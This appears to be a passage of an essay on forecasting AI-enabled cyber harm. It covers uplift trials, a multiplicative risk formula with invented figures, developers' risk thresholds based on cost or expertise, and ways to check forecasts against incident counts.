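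Existing trials are a weak basis for forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine, of which four had no stated number of participants, only one had published data and only one concerned hacking. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. But a trial sized to detect a fivefold uplift could easily miss a doubling, which might do more harm than a fivefold uplift if many more people used the model.

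Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon or attack a hospital, so they must use safer tasks and show that the results carry over. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest one possible standard, a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the safe task and uplift on the dangerous one. That is a low bar, since a correlation of 0.25 leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained.

Trials take months, so they also propose using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from newer models. Researchers would fit an equation to the results of past trials and run a new trial only when the equation predicted a worrying uplift. Fitting it would take many comparable trials, which don't yet exist. The laboratory trial with biology novices is also a reason for caution, since models with expert-level scores on written tests gave the novices little measurable help.

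### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

Quantitative risk models put adoption, skill and impact into one calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The invented example below starts with 200 criminals who each make 50 attempts a year.

| Situation | Attempts per attacker | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected annual damage |
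|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 2% | £100,000 | £20 million |
| Ten times as many attempts | 500 | 2% | £100,000 | £200 million |
| The same, with poorer victims and more alert defenders | 500 | 1% | £60,000 | £60 million |
| More skill, original number of attempts | 50 | 6% | £100,000 | £60 million |

Making ten times as many attempts causes ten times the damage, even though the attackers are no more skilled. The third row is more realistic, because attackers who expand tenfold will run out of easy, valuable targets, and defenders will learn to recognise the attackers. Damage still triples, as it would if the attackers had tripled their success rate. A test of skill might detect the change in the last row but would miss the changes in the second and third.

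*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same point about criminals whose main constraint is human labour. Volume can also matter more than skill because better skill can at most double the success rate of an attack that already works half the time, while the number of attempts has no such limit. But skill can raise the damage per success by giving attackers access to richer victims.

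#### Where the numbers come from

To calculate the risk, someone has to estimate how a benchmark score changes each factor. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that showed security experts the hardest hacking puzzle a hypothetical model could solve. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. From a baseline of 25% without AI, the estimates rose to 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

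The nine later models cover scenarios from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

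Volume can still matter most despite that finding, because it depends on the number of attackers as well as attempts per attacker. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and raises both attempts per attacker and the success rate by 50%. Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its increase, so the number of attackers accounts for 46% of the rise in damage and the other two factors for 27% each. Total attempts triple, and volume accounts for 73% of the rise, even though attempts per attacker isn't the largest factor.

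The finding also depends mostly on Claude's guesses. In the scenario that Claude and the human experts both assessed, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Claude had assumed that fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would keep criminals from making many more attempts, but the PaperCut campaign later reached at least 395 organisations in about two days.

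A more basic problem is that these models still rely on peak skill. The estimators based every factor, including the number of attempts, on the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. A price cut or a better scaffold could therefore let the same AI attack ten times as many targets without changing the estimate of harm. The models also leave out new measures by defenders. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and publish them partly so that critics can point to the ones they dispute.

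### Thresholds based on cost, speed or expertise

If cost and volume can change the harm this much, companies could include them in their thresholds, as a few already do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' definitions and finds many of them only weakly connected to evidence. Magic, an AI developer, sets its threshold partly at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. It also asks whether a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Two of Meta's scenarios involve attacks that take little time or cost significantly less than the same service on the black market.

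A threshold of this kind still needs a matching test. Meta lists solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level as the ability that would enable the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. The scenario includes cost and time, but an evaluator who followed that description of the ability would again be measuring puzzle skill.

The wording also has to specify whether the cost is per attempt or per success. Suppose an expert charges £1,200 for an attack that always works, while a model costs £120 per attempt and works 30% of the time. The model cuts the cost per attempt tenfold, but it cuts the cost per success only threefold, to £400.

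A company might say that a model crosses the threshold when it lets one operator with free tools take control of 5% of a standard set of small-business networks for less than £200 each. The invented model M from the reporting sheet took control of 6% of undefended networks at £100 each, so it would cross this threshold despite solving only 1 of 50 hard exploit tasks. With defenders present, it took control of 2% and would not cross it.

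#### Factors outside the developer's control

M's results show why a developer might object to such a threshold. The same model could be on either side of it, depending on how well other people defend their networks. M could also cross the threshold because a stranger published a better scaffold or a chipmaker made computing cheaper. The developer would then face new duties without having changed anything, and if M's weights were already public, it couldn't withdraw them.

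Current thresholds have this problem too. OpenAI's threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and what counts as reasonable depends on what defenders do. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a world without generative AI, and that world becomes harder to imagine as more attackers use generative AI. Even a model's score on a puzzle depends on the scaffold used to run it.

Evaluators could fix the networks, tools and prices for a year at a time, so that a change in the result would reflect a change in the model. Each year they would have to update these conditions and retest older models. A public body could supply the figures on defenders and free tools, since no developer is in a good position to collect them. This would make the developer's duties more predictable, but it would not solve the problem of weights that are already public.

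Anterola and colleagues propose thresholds based directly on expected harm. They multiply attempts, success and damage, subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and adjust for how the company releases the model. For example, a model that would add £60 million in annual damage through an ordinary public service might add £6 million if only vetted users had access, or £180 million as an open-weight model. These figures are invented, and the values in the paper are also illustrative. A company could then accept a model under one form of release and reject it under another.

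They use the definition of catastrophic risk in Californian and New York law as a benchmark, which includes more than $1 billion in damage. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because California's law concerns damage from a single incident and their calculation covers a year. This difference matters because $1 billion would increase the $500 billion in annual cybercrime by only 0.2%, so a threshold at that level of yearly damage could apply to a model that helps ordinary criminals only slightly. Incident statistics could not confirm such a small increase.

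### Checking forecasts against incidents

Established risk management standards emphasise comparing predicted outcomes with real ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in AI, the information for such comparisons is scattered and mostly reported voluntarily. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database don't require anyone to report and have no common format.

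Developers could still make forecasts that later evidence can contradict. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues for numerical estimates partly because a prediction that a model will "significantly" increase risk can hardly be proved wrong. A developer might predict 40 confirmed break-ins using its model in the first six months, with an 80% chance that the actual number will be between 10 and 150. It would publish the counting rules in advance, along with separate forecasts for tighter safeguards and for no safeguards, and an outside body would do the counting.

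Investigators can partly correct for unreported cases if they have two independent sources. Suppose an insurer knows of 60 break-ins and a government agency knows of 50, with 20 on both lists. The agency knows of a third of the insurer's cases. If it also knows of a third of all cases, the true total is about 150, although the two lists together contain only 90. This estimate would be too low if both sources tended to hear about the same prominent attacks.

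One forecast can be right by luck. If a developer's 80% ranges are accurate, about eight in ten should contain the true number, but with only ten forecasts there is still a 12% chance that six or fewer will. Several developers would have to make forecasts in the same format for years before anyone could judge the method.

Researchers can correct an estimate of harm sooner by checking each factor separately, because attempts are much more common than disasters. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities in a diagram and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose analysts think a model's success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. If investigators then see 9 successes in 300 attempts, the probability that the rate is 2% rises to about 90%.

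Such checks would work best for ordinary crime, which produces plenty of cases. A model of harm that correctly forecasts thousands of break-ins at small firms could still be badly wrong about an attack on a national payment system, where the attackers, defences and possible damage are all different. For such attacks, evaluators will probably have to keep relying on hardened test ranges and expert judgement.
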